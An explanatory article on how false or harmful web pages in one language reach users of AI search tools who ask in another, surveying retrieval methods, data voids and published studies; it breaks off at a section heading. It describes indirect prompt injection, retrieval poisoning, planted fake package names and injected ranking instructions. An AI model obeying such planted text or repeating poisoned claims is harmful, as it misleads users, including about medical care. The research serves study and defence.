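# Cross-language attacks on AI search: how harmful pages in one language reach users who ask in another

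## What is a cross-language attack on AI search?

AI search tools, such as ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, fetch web pages and use a language model to write an answer from them. Many of these tools can match a question in one language with a page in another. In a cross-language attack, someone publishes a false or harmful page in one language, and an AI search tool passes its content to people who asked in a different one. Those people could not have read the page and were unlikely to find it themselves. The word "attack" is a little too narrow, because a seller who sincerely believes in a product can also publish a false page that reaches people this way and does the same harm.

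In a hypothetical case, a woman in Finland has type 1 diabetes and needs insulin to live. She sees an advertisement for a food supplement and asks an AI search tool, in Finnish, whether it can replace her insulin. No Finnish doctor or agency has written about the supplement, and nobody has written about it in English. The only detailed page is in Portuguese, and its author falsely claims that patients can stop injecting insulin after three weeks.

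The query language and answer language here are Finnish, and the page language is Portuguese. *XRAG* (Liu, Trenous and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for this kind of system, gives a formal definition that fits: the answer is in the language of the question, and at least one of the retrieved articles is not. One Portuguese page among nine Finnish ones is enough to meet this definition.

### From the Finnish question to the Finnish answer

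AI search generally uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which retrieves documents, puts them in the model's input and generates an answer. In *Retrieval-augmented generation in multilingual settings*, Chirkova, Rau and colleagues (2024) built a RAG pipeline for 13 languages from off-the-shelf parts. Their pipeline, with a safety filter added, gives a fair picture of what happens to the woman's question.

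1. The tool turns her question into a search query. It may pass on her words unchanged, or a model may rewrite or translate them first.
2. The *retriever* selects candidate pages. It converts the query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (a multilingual embedding, if translations of one sentence get similar numbers) and compares that list with the ones it computed in advance for every page. This is fast, because the retriever never has to process the query and a page together. The Portuguese page about the supplement becomes a candidate.
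3. The *reranker*, a slower model, does process the query together with each candidate, and reorders them. Only the top few go further.
4. A *safety filter*, which is a separate model or rule, blocks harmful questions, pages or answers. Chirkova and colleagues' research pipeline has none. A commercial product may have filters at several points.
5. The language model receives the question, the surviving pages and the operator's standing instructions, and writes the answer.
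6. The user sees the result. In most of the seven commercial products that Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, examined, this has three parts: the answer, the references attached to its paragraphs, and a longer list of sources that usually stays closed until the user clicks on it.

A filter that screens questions doesn't protect this woman, because her question is harmless. Any protection has to come from a check on the Portuguese text, a check on the finished Finnish answer, or the model's own handling of the claim.

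People who ask in smaller languages would lose a good deal if AI search used only pages in their own language. Chirkova and colleagues tested Finnish questions against Wikipedia, which in their data had 1.5 million passages in Finnish, 4.7 million in Portuguese and 25 million in English. They scored each reply by the share of the correct answer's three-letter sequences that it contained. On a set of questions translated from English, the score was 45.2 with Finnish passages only and 60.7 with passages in all languages. On a second set, whose answers are in Wikipedia in the question's own language or in English, the score barely changed (58.9 to 59.1). The gain therefore seems to depend on which languages have the answer. Liu and colleagues also mention an initial study of real traffic from users in Germany, Japan and Spain, in which English and native-language search results together did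 better than either alone.

Unlike Wikipedia, most of the open web has no volunteer editors, so searching it in more languages brings in whatever anyone has published in those languages.

### Where the good pages are missing

The false page reaches the top in this example because it has no competition. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) call a search term a "data void" when the available material is limited, absent or deeply problematic. One of their examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a search term for a Texas town of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results for it, but the first page held mostly automatically generated entries from weather and property sites. Anyone who wrote new pages with the town's name and did a little search engine optimization could have taken over that first page.

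A question can have fifty sound answers in English and none in Finnish. Cross-language retrieval then fills the Finnish void with a sound English answer. But in the supplement example, the only answer available to fill the void is wrong.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to chatbots with web search. They ran a small audit using English prompts about claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites. They argue that such a claim surfaces in an answer only when the user asks something highly specific, good sources have neglected the topic, and the chatbot's safeguards fail. They conclude that users are unlikely to meet this material under normal conditions. That is reasonable for questions in English, the language with the most pages, but the audit is weaker evidence about questions in Finnish, where poorly covered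 topics are presumably more common, and weaker still about questions in Igbo.

Researchers call languages like Igbo low-resource because little text in them exists for training models and filters. The label is relative, and the cutoff is partly a convention. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, grouped languages by their share of mC4, a large public collection of web text. Chinese and Hindi fell in the higher-resource group, and Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole in the lower. Nawal and colleagues add that nobody outside the companies that train the models knows how much of each language went into a given model.

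### Three kinds of harmful page

The supplement page contains a *false claim*. It contains no instructions for the model and breaks no obvious rule, so a filter that looks for violent or criminal content is unlikely to stop it.

Other pages carry *dangerous instructions or links*, such as a recipe for something toxic or a link to a phishing site or malware download. Luo and colleagues report that in November 2024 a developer lost about $2,500 after using code from ChatGPT Search. The code directed him to a fake service for the Solana cryptocurrency network, where he handed over his private key. In their own test, they derived search queries from 100 confirmed malicious websites and entered them into the seven products. They rated 47% of the responses as risky, and 34% cited the harmful content directly in the answer. These results show that a harmless-looking query can produce a risky response,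 but they don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary searches, because the queries were derived from sites already known to be malicious.

The remaining kind holds *hidden instructions to the model*. An attacker writes commands into a page, and a model that reads the page while helping someone else may carry them out. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for this in *Not what you've signed up for*. They found that text invisible to human visitors still affected Bing Chat when it read the page. The Portuguese page could contain an invisible line that tells any model to leave out medical warnings. A reader fluent in Portuguese would miss that line too, so the language barrier here mainly affects whether a filter recognises the command.

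All three kinds can come from *poisoning*, which means placing pages where a retriever will find them in order to change the answers. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who picks a question and a wrong answer in advance, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook", and then plants texts that lead a RAG system to give that answer. The planted texts can be ordinary false prose without any commands.

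### Two kinds of user

The woman in Finland is an *innocent user*. She asks a fair question and the system misleads her. The other type of user in this literature is the *user who seeks harm*, who wants the dangerous material and hopes the tool will find and explain it.

Many safety studies test only users who seek harm. In a careful recent example, Nawal and colleagues paired each of 296 harmful requests with a web page that directly assists the harmful act, and varied the languages of the request, the page and the answer separately. In their main set-up, the request already contains the page's address. This is a sensible way to isolate the model's behaviour, but it does not test whether a search would have found the page. The protection they test is refusal, which depends on the request looking harmful.

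An innocent user's request gives the system no reason to refuse. The system should answer it, but must notice if a page is wrong or a link is malicious. A model could be excellent at refusing would-be poisoners in Swahili and still repeat the claim about insulin. Results for one kind of user therefore apply only partly to the other, mostly where they concern how a model treats a page's text after retrieving it.

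### What the reader can no longer check

If the page about the supplement were in Finnish, the woman could open it and quickly see whether it reads like an advertisement or whether its publisher sells the capsules. She could also check whether the tool's answer had dropped a "may" or a "some patients". She can't make these checks when the page is in Portuguese. The model has also rewritten the claim in calm, correct Finnish, removing the clumsy wording that might have warned her. Machine translation in her browser would let her make some of these checks, but only if she opened the page, and she still wouldn't know which Portuguese publishers to trust.

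Most people probably would not check the sources cited in an AI answer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 participants put their own questions to a chatbot and rate the replies. Participants checked the citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, just under 10%. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had drawn them at random from other people's questions, although random citations raised it less than relevant ones. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with 4,927 participants in the United States and also found that reference links increased trust. It made no difference whether the links were valid.

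The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether people can sense a bad citation, and neither used sources in a language the participants could not read. It seems a fair guess that a Finnish reader does no better with a Portuguese link than Americans did with English ones. Greshake and colleagues likewise wrote in 2023 that manipulation becomes riskier where information is harder to verify, and gave a different language as an example, but they did not measure this.

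People also often see AI answers when they search for health information. Li and Aral ran 11,372 real search queries through Google in seven countries, not including Finland, and 51% of the non-Covid health queries returned an AI answer.

### The chance that the page does harm

Two better-known problems resemble this one. In the first, a user who wants the harm translates their request to avoid a refusal, which changes only the language of the question. In the second, an attacker tampers with training data, which changes the model itself before anyone asks a question. In *TUBA*, for example, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) corrupted training examples in one or two languages and produced the planted behaviour in others.

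In a cross-language attack on AI search the model can be entirely sound. The page has to get through three stages while the tool is answering, and the probabilities multiply:

chance of harm = P(page retrieved) × P(passes the filters, given retrieved) × P(shapes the answer, given passed)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the retriever finds the Portuguese page for 40% of the ways a Finn might word the question. The filters let the page through 90% of the time, and the model then repeats the claim half the time. The claim would reach the user in 18% of cases (0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5). Raising the share of cases the filters block from 10% to 20% would lower this only to 16%, while a retriever that found the page for 10% of wordings would lower it to 4.5%.

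"Harm" here is shorthand for the false claim reaching the user's screen. The product gives the chance of that happening and doesn't measure whether she then stops taking her insulin.

The conditions "given retrieved" and "given passed" restrict how published figures can be used. The attack by Zou and colleagues has a retrieval condition and a generation condition but no filter to pass. They point out that the two conditions can conflict, since a text that merely repeats the user's question is very easy to retrieve but may not steer the answer. They solve this by joining two passages, one written to be retrieved and one written to steer the answer. Pages that rank well are therefore not a random sample of harmful pages, and one cannot simply multiply a retrieval rate from one experiment by a persuasion rate from another, especially when the languages and models differ.

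## How does a page in one language get retrieved for a question in another?

A search system can connect the woman's Finnish question with the Portuguese page by translating the question, translating pages in advance, or comparing multilingual embeddings of the two. The choice affects which languages an attacker can use. Translation allows matches only in the languages that the operator translates into, while a multilingual embedding model allows them, more or less well, in every language in its training data.

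### Translating the question or the pages

In query translation, the tool detects that a question is in Finnish, for example, translates it into Portuguese and runs an ordinary Portuguese search. A rough translation can be enough. In *Bridging Language Gaps*, a survey of the field, Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit (2025) point out that the search needs the right terms rather than correct grammar, and that a system can put several alternative translations into one query. Very short queries are hard to translate because two or three words provide little context.

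The tool also has to pick a target language before it knows where the answer is. A common choice is to translate every question into English. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, tested this on Wikipedia. The top 50 results included the passage with the answer for 16% of Korean questions and for 25% of the same questions translated into English. For German, the figure rose from 22% to 26%. But a tool that translates only into English never sends a Portuguese query, so the supplement page would have to turn up in an English search.

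In document translation, the operator translates every page into a chosen language before anyone asks a question, then searches the translations. Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit (2025), in *What Drives Cross-Lingual Ranking?*, compared this with other methods, using English as the chosen language. With keyword search, it helped people who asked in English and hardly anyone else, since a Finnish question shares no more words with an English translation than with a Portuguese original. To serve Finnish users this way, an operator would have to translate the pages into Finnish or also translate the question into English.

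### Comparing meanings as numbers

Embeddings avoid the choice of a target language. BGE-M3 and Multilingual-E5-Large, two widely used open retrievers, each turn a text into 1,024 numbers, whatever its language. The retriever then measures how closely the question's numbers and a page's numbers point in the same direction, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) / (|q| × |d|)

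Here q is the question, d is the page, and |q| and |d| are the lengths of their lists when treated as arrows. A score of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles, so the question and page effectively have nothing in common.

Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, measuring how much a text is about the supplement as a substitute for insulin, how much it is about diabetes in general, and whether it is in Finnish. (The individual numbers in real embeddings have no such clear meanings.) The woman's question is (2, 1, 1) and the Portuguese page is (2, 1, 0). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 4 + 1 + 0 = 5. Dividing that by the product of the two lengths, √6 and √5, gives a cosine of 5/√30, or about 0.91. The only competing page in Finnish is about storing insulin in summer and is barely relevant.

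| Page | Numbers | Cosine with the question | Cosine if language counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese page about the supplement | (2, 1, 0) | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Finnish page about storing insulin | (0, 2, 1) | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Good Finnish page about the supplement, added later | (2, 2, 1) | 0.95 | 0.97 |

In the first set of scores, the Portuguese page is far ahead of the Finnish storage page. If a Finnish diabetes nurse then publishes a page explaining that the supplement cannot replace insulin, her page ranks first and the Portuguese page drops to second.

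The last column shows a retriever that gives more weight to language, with every 1 in the third position changed to a 3 in both the question and the pages. Now even the page about storing insulin outranks the Portuguese one.

The seller's Portuguese page still reaches the model from second place, because the reranker in a typical research pipeline keeps five passages. About five pages would have to rank above it to keep it out. The nurse's page gives the model a source that contradicts the false claim, but the model may not rely on it.

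### How a retriever learns to ignore language, or doesn't

The numbers come from *contrastive training*. The developers show the model a question, a page that answers it (d⁺) and some pages that don't (d⁻). They then adjust the model so that the question moves closer to the right page and away from the wrong ones. A standard form of the quantity they minimise is:

loss = −log [ e^(cos(q, d⁺)/τ) / ( e^(cos(q, d⁺)/τ) + Σ e^(cos(q, d⁻)/τ) ) ]

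The fraction is the right page's share of the total score, so the loss is near zero when that share is close to 1. The constant τ, called the temperature, sets how much small differences in score affect the loss. If we treat the Portuguese page as the right answer (it is at least on the right topic) and the insulin storage page as the wrong one, with τ = 0.1, the loss is about 0.03 for the first set of scores and about 2.3 for the second. Training on this pair would teach the model to give language less weight.

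If nearly all the training pairs are in a single language, however, that pressure is missing. Giving weight to language may even help, because it makes wrong pages in other languages easier to reject. This is a plausible but unproven source of the language preferences described below.

Even a multilingual model needs this kind of training to match queries with documents in other languages. In Goworek and colleagues' experiment, XLM-R, a model trained on text in 100 languages but not for retrieval, had the right document in its top 100 for 1.0%, 1.6% and 4.3% of queries in three collections. After contrastive training on pairs of queries and documents, those figures rose to 21%, 77% and 96%. Nomic, a model already trained for cross-language retrieval, scored between 83% and 98% with no extra training. Translating all the documents into English first made little difference to Nomic, raising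 two of its scores slightly and lowering one.

The collections held only about 7,000 to 26,000 documents, so reaching the top 100 was much easier than it would be on the web. Finnish appeared in only one of them, as a page language for English queries. Still, a good multilingual retriever can clearly match a question with a page the person asking couldn't read.

### What keyword search adds

Keyword search mostly can't match a question to a page in another language. BM25, the standard method, scores a page by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. On one collection, Goworek and colleagues found that BM25 put the right document in the top ten for 30% of English queries searching Spanish documents, 0.2% of Japanese queries searching English documents, and none of the English queries searching Chinese documents.

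BM25 can still match text that looks the same in both languages, such as names, numbers and some loanwords. "Insulin" is *insuliini* in Finnish and *insulina* in Portuguese, so an exact match misses it, although a system that breaks words into fragments might catch the shared beginning. Finnish also adds case endings to names, which can prevent an exact match. But if the woman types the supplement's brand name as it appears on the bottle, BM25 can match a rare word that appears on very few pages, including the seller's.

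Many systems run both kinds of search and merge the lists. One popular way is reciprocal rank fusion, which Goworek and colleagues' survey reports in commercial products such as Microsoft's Azure AI. It ignores the raw scores and uses only each page's position in each list:

combined score = sum over the lists of 1 / (60 + position)

A mixed system adds 1/(60 + rank) to a page's score for each list the page appears in, where 60 is the customary constant. In a large index, the Finnish page about storing insulin might rank first by keywords and thirtieth by embeddings, for a score of 1/61 + 1/90 = 0.0275. The Portuguese page, first by embeddings but absent from the keyword list, scores only 1/61 = 0.0164. If the brand name lifts it to tenth in the keyword list, its score rises to 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307, higher than the Finnish page's. So a mixed system tends to favor pages in the user's own language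 unless the question contains a distinctive name, as questions about obscure new products usually do.

Web search engines also use signals other than a page's text, including links from other sites, freshness and clicks. An obscure page presumably does badly on most of these, but this would matter less when no other page fits the question.

### Which languages retrievers prefer

In *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*, Park and Lee (2025) measured how much a page's language affects its rank. They retrieved Wikipedia passages for a question, translated those in other languages into the question's language, and ranked them all again. Translation keeps a passage's content the same, apart from translation errors, so a passage that climbs must have been ranked lower because of its language. The score is the number of places gained as a percentage of the number the passage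 could have gained. A passage that moves from ninth to fifth gains four of a possible eight places, so it scores 50.

They used about 2,700 questions in eight languages, without Finnish, and searched English Wikipedia together with the edition in the user's language. With BGE-M3 doing the reranking:

- For English questions, translating passages into English scored 56, and translating them into Korean scored 33.
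- For Korean questions, Korean scored 41, English 43 and Chinese 34.
- For Portuguese questions, Portuguese scored 39 and English 47.

Passages in English or in the language of the question therefore had the largest advantage, and the advantage was often greater for English. Park and Lee attribute this to the amount of English in the models' training data.

The same two researchers, with two new co-authors, later revised that conclusion (Park et al., 2026). They point out that the benchmark's answers are mostly in English. By their count, English Wikipedia had the answer passage for 73% of the questions, while none of the six other editions they list had it for more than 1.4%. They used a regression to estimate how much of each preference score came from imbalances like this, and treated the rest as the retriever's real preference. After this adjustment, the score for English on Korean questions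 fell from 44 to 38, while the score for Korean rose slightly to 43.

They conclude that retrievers fundamentally favour pages in the language of the question, but their table only partly supports this. After the correction, the question's language comes first for English, Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese, but English still leads for French, Italian and Spanish questions, and Japanese narrowly leads for Korean ones. Retrievers do seem to favour the user's language, and their preference for English seems smaller and less consistent than the 2025 figures suggested. A mostly English index will return many English pages even if the retriever is neutral, so the cause matters less than the outcome for exposure to a harmful page.

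Rerankers show a similar pattern. *All Languages Matter* (2026) reports that about 60% of the documents one popular reranker selected were in English or the language of the question.

The protection a good local page gives depends heavily on which retriever a product uses. *MLAIRE* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 retrievers on collections where the same passage exists in many languages, and recorded how often the version in the user's language scored highest. With 12 versions to choose from, chance would give 8%. The rate was 99.9% for Multilingual-E5-Large, 52% for PPLX-Embed-v1-4B and 24% for LaBSE. The more accurate retrievers tended to have a weaker preference for the user's language (correlations from −0.32 to −0.50), so they may well protect users less.

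### What happens in a data void

This helps the woman only if a good Finnish page exists. Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing what happens when one doesn't, in *The Cross-Lingual Cost*. They took laws and travel advice from two United Arab Emirates government websites, where every document exists in Arabic and English, and kept only one randomly chosen language version of each. They then generated about 3,600 questions, each in a randomly chosen language. When a question and the document that answered it were in different languages, the collection had related documents in the user's language but usually not the answer, which created a small, artificial data void.

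The table gives the percentage of questions for which a passage with the answer reached the top 20.

| Question and page | BGE-M3, laws | BGE-M3, travel | Multilingual-E5, laws | Multilingual-E5, travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language | 89 | 93 | 88 | 92 |
| Arabic question, English page | 89 | 91 | 51 | 55 |
| English question, Arabic page | 56 | 79 | 41 | 64 |

BGE-M3 found English pages for Arabic questions about as well as it found Arabic pages, but it had trouble finding Arabic pages for English questions. Multilingual-E5, which showed a near-perfect preference for the user's language in Jang and colleagues' test, did much worse in both directions.

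When Amiraz and colleagues restricted each search to the language that held the answer, the gaps almost disappeared. So the retrievers could match an English question with an Arabic page well, but less relevant pages in another language had been crowding out the right one. The insulin storage page in the last column of the first table competes in the same way. A retriever that strongly favours the user's language can fill a void with irrelevant local pages, which doesn't help the user but does keep the false page out. The fewer such local pages there are, the more likely the foreign page is to be retrieved.

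These results suggest that P(page retrieved), the first factor in the chance of harm, is somewhere between 41% and 91% when the only real answer is in another language. That range comes from one language pair and small collections (the larger had about 1.5 million words), and the researchers generated each question from the page that answered it. The true figure could be much lower on the open web, where far more pages compete, but it could also be high for a question that names a product nobody else has written about.

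Researchers mostly treat the preference for the user's language as a defect and have ways to reduce it. Amiraz and colleagues retrieved ten passages from each language, which raised overall retrieval by 3 to 5 percentage points for BGE-M3 and about 20 for Multilingual-E5. *SHIFT* (2026) adjusts each page's embedding to remove the estimated effect of its language. In the three-number example, a perfect adjustment would raise the Portuguese page to 1.00, above the nurse's page at 0.95. These methods help the supplement seller's page as much as they help good foreign pages.

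### Agents that choose their own search languages

The pipeline described so far is fixed, whereas a search agent is a language model that writes its own queries, reads the results and decides what to search for next. It can also choose which language to search in. In *MARS* (2026), for example, the agent's instructions let it choose among language editions of Wikipedia and encourage it to translate or transliterate important names.

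Agents also search more than once. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that Claude made a median of two web queries per prompt and Grok made four. If each query independently had a 20% chance of finding the Portuguese page, two queries would find it 36% of the time and four would find it 59%. Real queries about the same question resemble each other, so the true increase would be smaller.

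*COCOONBENCH* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents move between languages. It contains 200 puzzles built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and each puzzle needs clues that are accessible only through different languages. One puzzle leads to the town of Čelinac through a church whose only usable name is in French and a person whose only usable name is in Serbian. The researchers wrote each puzzle in English, Chinese and a third language connected with one of the clues, and gave ten models live Google results. Average accuracy ranged from 33.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

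In about two-thirds of the failures that the researchers could classify, the agent had not yet searched in all the languages it needed. In 38% it searched in some of the right languages but missed others, in 22% it switched to a language that didn't help with the puzzle, and in only 5.8% it stayed in the language of the question or fell back on English. Wrong turns were about twice as common when the question was in the language connected with a clue as when it was in English or Chinese.

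The user's language is hard to rely on as a barrier because agents readily search in other languages, and not always the right ones. A Finnish question about a product with a Portuguese manufacturer would give an agent a sensible reason to search in Portuguese, where it would find the seller's page. The study probably overstates how much an everyday tool would search in other languages, because its puzzles required several languages and the agents had up to six hours for each. It also didn't include harmful pages, so it measures where agents search but provides little evidence of how they would handle a false claim.

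### What is known about the products people use

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, so language barriers in AI search matter to many people.

The most detailed public figures on how ChatGPT searches for non-English prompts come from Peec AI, an analytics firm with a commercial interest in the subject. Its study, *ChatGPT searches in English, even when you don't*, analysed more than 10 million prompts and 20 million of the background queries that ChatGPT generated from them. It included only prompts whose language matched the user's location, such as Polish prompts from Poland. *ChatGPT searches in English*, a summary of the study, reports that 43% of the background queries for non-English prompts were in English. The share of prompts that led to at least one English query ranged from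 66% for Spanish to 94% for Turkish.

Peec AI's overall share of nearly 78% contradicts its claim that every non-English session included an English search. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Often Switches To English In Fan-Out Queries* reports the 78%, which is the safer figure. The prompts came from Peec AI's own platform, so they may not resemble what ordinary people ask.

A separate analysis of dozens of multilingual websites, published in Search Engine Land, also found that ChatGPT strongly favours English pages. Google's AI search and Microsoft's Copilot did not show the same bias. This is trade-press research, but it suggests that a result for one product may not hold for another.

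Academic evidence on deployed products is more indirect. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked three search engines and four AI models with web search about 1,901 news events in nine countries. For local users asking in their own language, 41.3% of the news from the search engines was domestic, and the share from the AI models was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. The study classifies news outlets by where they are based, not by language, so a Spanish article from Madrid counts as foreign for a reader in Mexico. The results therefore show that AI search draws more on foreign sources for these users, but not how often those sources are in another language.

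If ChatGPT does add English queries to Finnish questions, an English page making the same false claim would be more likely to be retrieved than the Portuguese page. The English page would match the query directly, whereas an English query would find the Portuguese page mainly through the brand name or an index that uses multilingual embeddings. The English page would also match queries added for people asking in Turkish, Polish and many other languages.

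All of these figures come from outside observers, who can record the queries a tool sends and the sources it cites but can't tell whether its search index uses multilingual embeddings, how much weight the ranking gives a page's language, or whether the operator translates pages first. Kerche and colleagues note that many AI models get their results from existing search engines, so some of those choices may be made by a different company from the one that provides the answer.

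## Can an attacker get a planted page into the results across languages?

A planted page has to meet the two conditions that Zou and colleagues set out in *PoisonedRAG* in 2024. The *retrieval condition* is that the page ranks among the k pages that the retriever passes on:

planted page ∈ TopK(question, existing pages + planted pages)

The *generation condition* is that the model gives the attacker's answer when it reads the question together with the planted text. *ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) points out that earlier attacks tended to focus on either getting passages retrieved or steering the answer, neglecting the other. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question in collections of millions of texts and got the answer they wanted about 90% of the time.

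Their questions and planted texts were in English. If an attack fails when the question and planted text are in different languages, the most likely reason is that the search system doesn't retrieve the planted text.

### Harmful pages that are already online

The seven-product test by Luo and colleagues used pages that criminals had already published. The team collected about 24,000 addresses from three databases of reported threats, discarded dead and unsuitable ones, checked the rest by hand and drew 100 at random from the 325 that remained. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to reduce each site's title and headings to five keywords, then to reword the keywords as an everyday question. They entered the keywords and the question separately into each product.

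An answer counted as high risk if it cited a malicious site without a warning, and as medium risk if it added a warning or pointed to the legitimate site. Of the keyword answers, 34% cited harmful content, 24% without a warning and 10% with one. The table shows how many of each product's 100 answers were high risk.

| Product | Five keywords | Everyday question |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Search | 12 | 5 |
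| Copilot | 14 | 11 |
| Doubao | 10 | 18 |
| Perplexity Pro | 26 | 18 |
| TextCortex | 34 | 29 |
| Kimi | 32 | 40 |
| Grok | 41 | 44 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that everyday questions are generally safer. Risky answers fell from 337 to 307 out of 700, but high-risk ones barely changed, from 169 to 165.

Two Chinese products, Doubao and Kimi, did worse with everyday questions. They refused some bare keywords, such as "gambling", but answered when the word appeared in an ordinary English sentence. Most of the questions were in English, and the researchers suspect that these two products have weaker safety training in that language. That guess is the only hint about language in the results. The team didn't record what language the malicious pages were in, so we can't tell how many of them reached users who asked in a different language. The tests date from around the start of 2025, and the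 companies have presumably changed their models since.

The team also asked the products directly about 217 malicious addresses that had first appeared only in the list of sources. In 135 cases (62%), the answer was now high risk. This result matters more for people who can't read the page, since a Finnish reader who finds a Portuguese link under an answer might well paste it back into the tool and ask what the page says.

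Luo and colleagues also planted documentation they had written for an invented trading platform, including code that would send a user's private key to a stranger. Perplexity repeated the code with all eight models they tried. They then built an official site for another invented subject and, about three weeks later, put an imitation online that claimed to be the only reliable source. With every model, Perplexity treated the imitation as the official site, and with six of the eight it used nothing from the original.

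The researchers did no search engine optimization, but they had checked beforehand that nobody else used the invented names, so their pages filled a data void they had created. Their results are a fair guide to what might happen when someone searches for a brand-new supplement by name, but not when someone asks about insulin, which thousands of established pages cover.

In the proposed defence, a language model rereads the finished answer and a separate detector checks its links. With this defence, 12 of 70 high-risk answers remained high risk, compared with 64 when a model reread them without the detector. An answer with a warning counted as fixed even if it still contained the malicious link.

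The detector also raises many false alarms. The paper reports a rate of 34%, but calculates it by dividing the false alarms by all links, including the malicious ones. One row of the data is also wrong, listing 138 risky links out of 70 for Grok. Without that row, the detector flagged 306 of 561 harmless links, or 55%. People who see warnings on about half of harmless links will probably stop reading the warnings.

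### Planting in one language and asking in another

None of the studies described here ran the obvious experiment, which is to plant a page in one language, ask about it only in another, and count how often the page reaches the model.

Ye and colleagues came closest, with an attack on assistants that consult existing code and manuals before writing computer code. In their planted documents, they recommended a false package name, such as "matplotlib_safe" instead of matplotlib, a popular charting package. An attacker could publish malware under the false name, and a programmer who trusted the assistant would install it. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the assistant's code loaded the false package.

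After testing in English, the researchers repeated the test with the questions translated into Chinese and French, apparently against the same collection. The table gives simple averages over the 12 false names they tried, with DeepSeek-V3 writing the code.

| Language of the question | Planted documents in the top ten | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| English | 6.0 | 17% |
| Chinese | 4.1 | 29% |
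| French | 4.6 | 34% |

The planted documents lost between a quarter and a third of their places in the top ten, and the number fell for all 12 names in both languages. Yet the attack succeeded more often, which Ye and colleagues don't explain. The model may rely more on retrieved documents when the question isn't in English. But the samples are too small to support firm conclusions about success rates, so the drop in retrieval is the more reliable result. The success rates for one package move in steps of one eighth, which implies eight test questions, and five of the 12 names imitate the same package.

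This is an imperfect test of cross-language planting for two reasons. First, the planted documents contained comments written to persuade the model, and each comment could be in any of eight languages, depending on which version worked best in trials. A French question may therefore have been tested against a document with a French comment. Second, code is unusual text, because a package name is the same in Chinese as in English. The retriever in the main experiments was built for English, and if it was also used here, shared names probably explain much of its performance on Chinese questions. The result is therefore more relevant to a Finnish question that contains the supplement's brand name than to one that describes the product in ordinary Finnish words.

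In *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a test on mMARCO, a multilingual version of a standard set of search questions and passages. They report that language made no difference to their findings. In describing this result, however, they don't name the languages or say whether any question had to find a passage in a different language. Each question and its passages may have been in the same language. The test therefore suggests that planting works outside English, but it can't be counted as evidence that planting works across languages.

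They mainly studied what happens when several attackers want different answers to the same question. On mMARCO, the version of PoisonedRAG with access to the retriever's internals succeeded 88% of the time alone and 11% of the time against rivals. The success rate of GASLITE, which is especially good at getting its pages retrieved, fell only from 83% to 51%. The results in English were similar.

The reason is mostly that the model received only five pages per question. Each attacker planted five, so the one who ranked best could fill all the places. Once retrieved, the two methods' pages were about equally persuasive. When Chen and colleagues put a single page from each method directly into the English results, the model gave the planted answer 73% of the time with PoisonedRAG's page and 74% with GASLITE's.

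How much competition an attacker faces depends on the topic. Many people want to influence answers about elections or vaccines. An obscure supplement has one seller, so the higher figures for a lone attacker fit that case better.

### Whether a model credits text in another language

A page that the retriever selects still needs a high score from the reranker. *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (Vo, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar task, in which a language model judges whether a passage is relevant to a question. Researchers use such models to evaluate search engines.

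The team took questions and passages from a standard English test collection and inserted text into the passages. The inserted text either repeated the question or told the model to rate the passage highly, and each kind was written in eight languages. The table shows how often the two models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B, rated a passage higher than human judges did.

| Language of the inserted text | GPT-OSS, question | GPT-OSS, instruction | Qwen3, question | Qwen3, instruction |
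|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing inserted | 22% | 22% | 26% | 26% |
| English | 27% | 69% | 38% | 54% |
| Arabic | 28% | 25% | 35% | 50% |
| Hebrew | 27% | 28% | 34% | 51% |
| Irish | 25% | 21% | 31% | 31% |
| Russian | 30% | 38% | 35% | 62% |
| Swahili | 26% | 18% | 30% | 35% |
| Thai | 30% | 22% | 35% | 43% |
| Vietnamese | 31% | 28% | 36% | 54% |

Repeating the question raised the error rate in every language. Even a Thai version of an English question made both models rate an irrelevant English passage higher. The increases for GPT-OSS are modest, though, and the paper's text gives baselines three points lower than its table does, so a rise of three or four points is weak evidence.

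Instructions had much larger effects, but their effects depended on the language. English instructions easily swayed GPT-OSS and Russian ones swayed it somewhat, while instructions in Irish, Swahili and Thai did not raise its error rate. An attacker who writes in a low-resource language may have more trouble getting the model to follow instructions.

Vo and colleagues call the study preliminary. It shows that a model can rate a passage higher for matching text in a language other than the question's. But the models received each passage directly, without any search. Most of each passage was also in English, so the study did not test pages written entirely in another language, such as Portuguese.

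### What happens in a fuller search system

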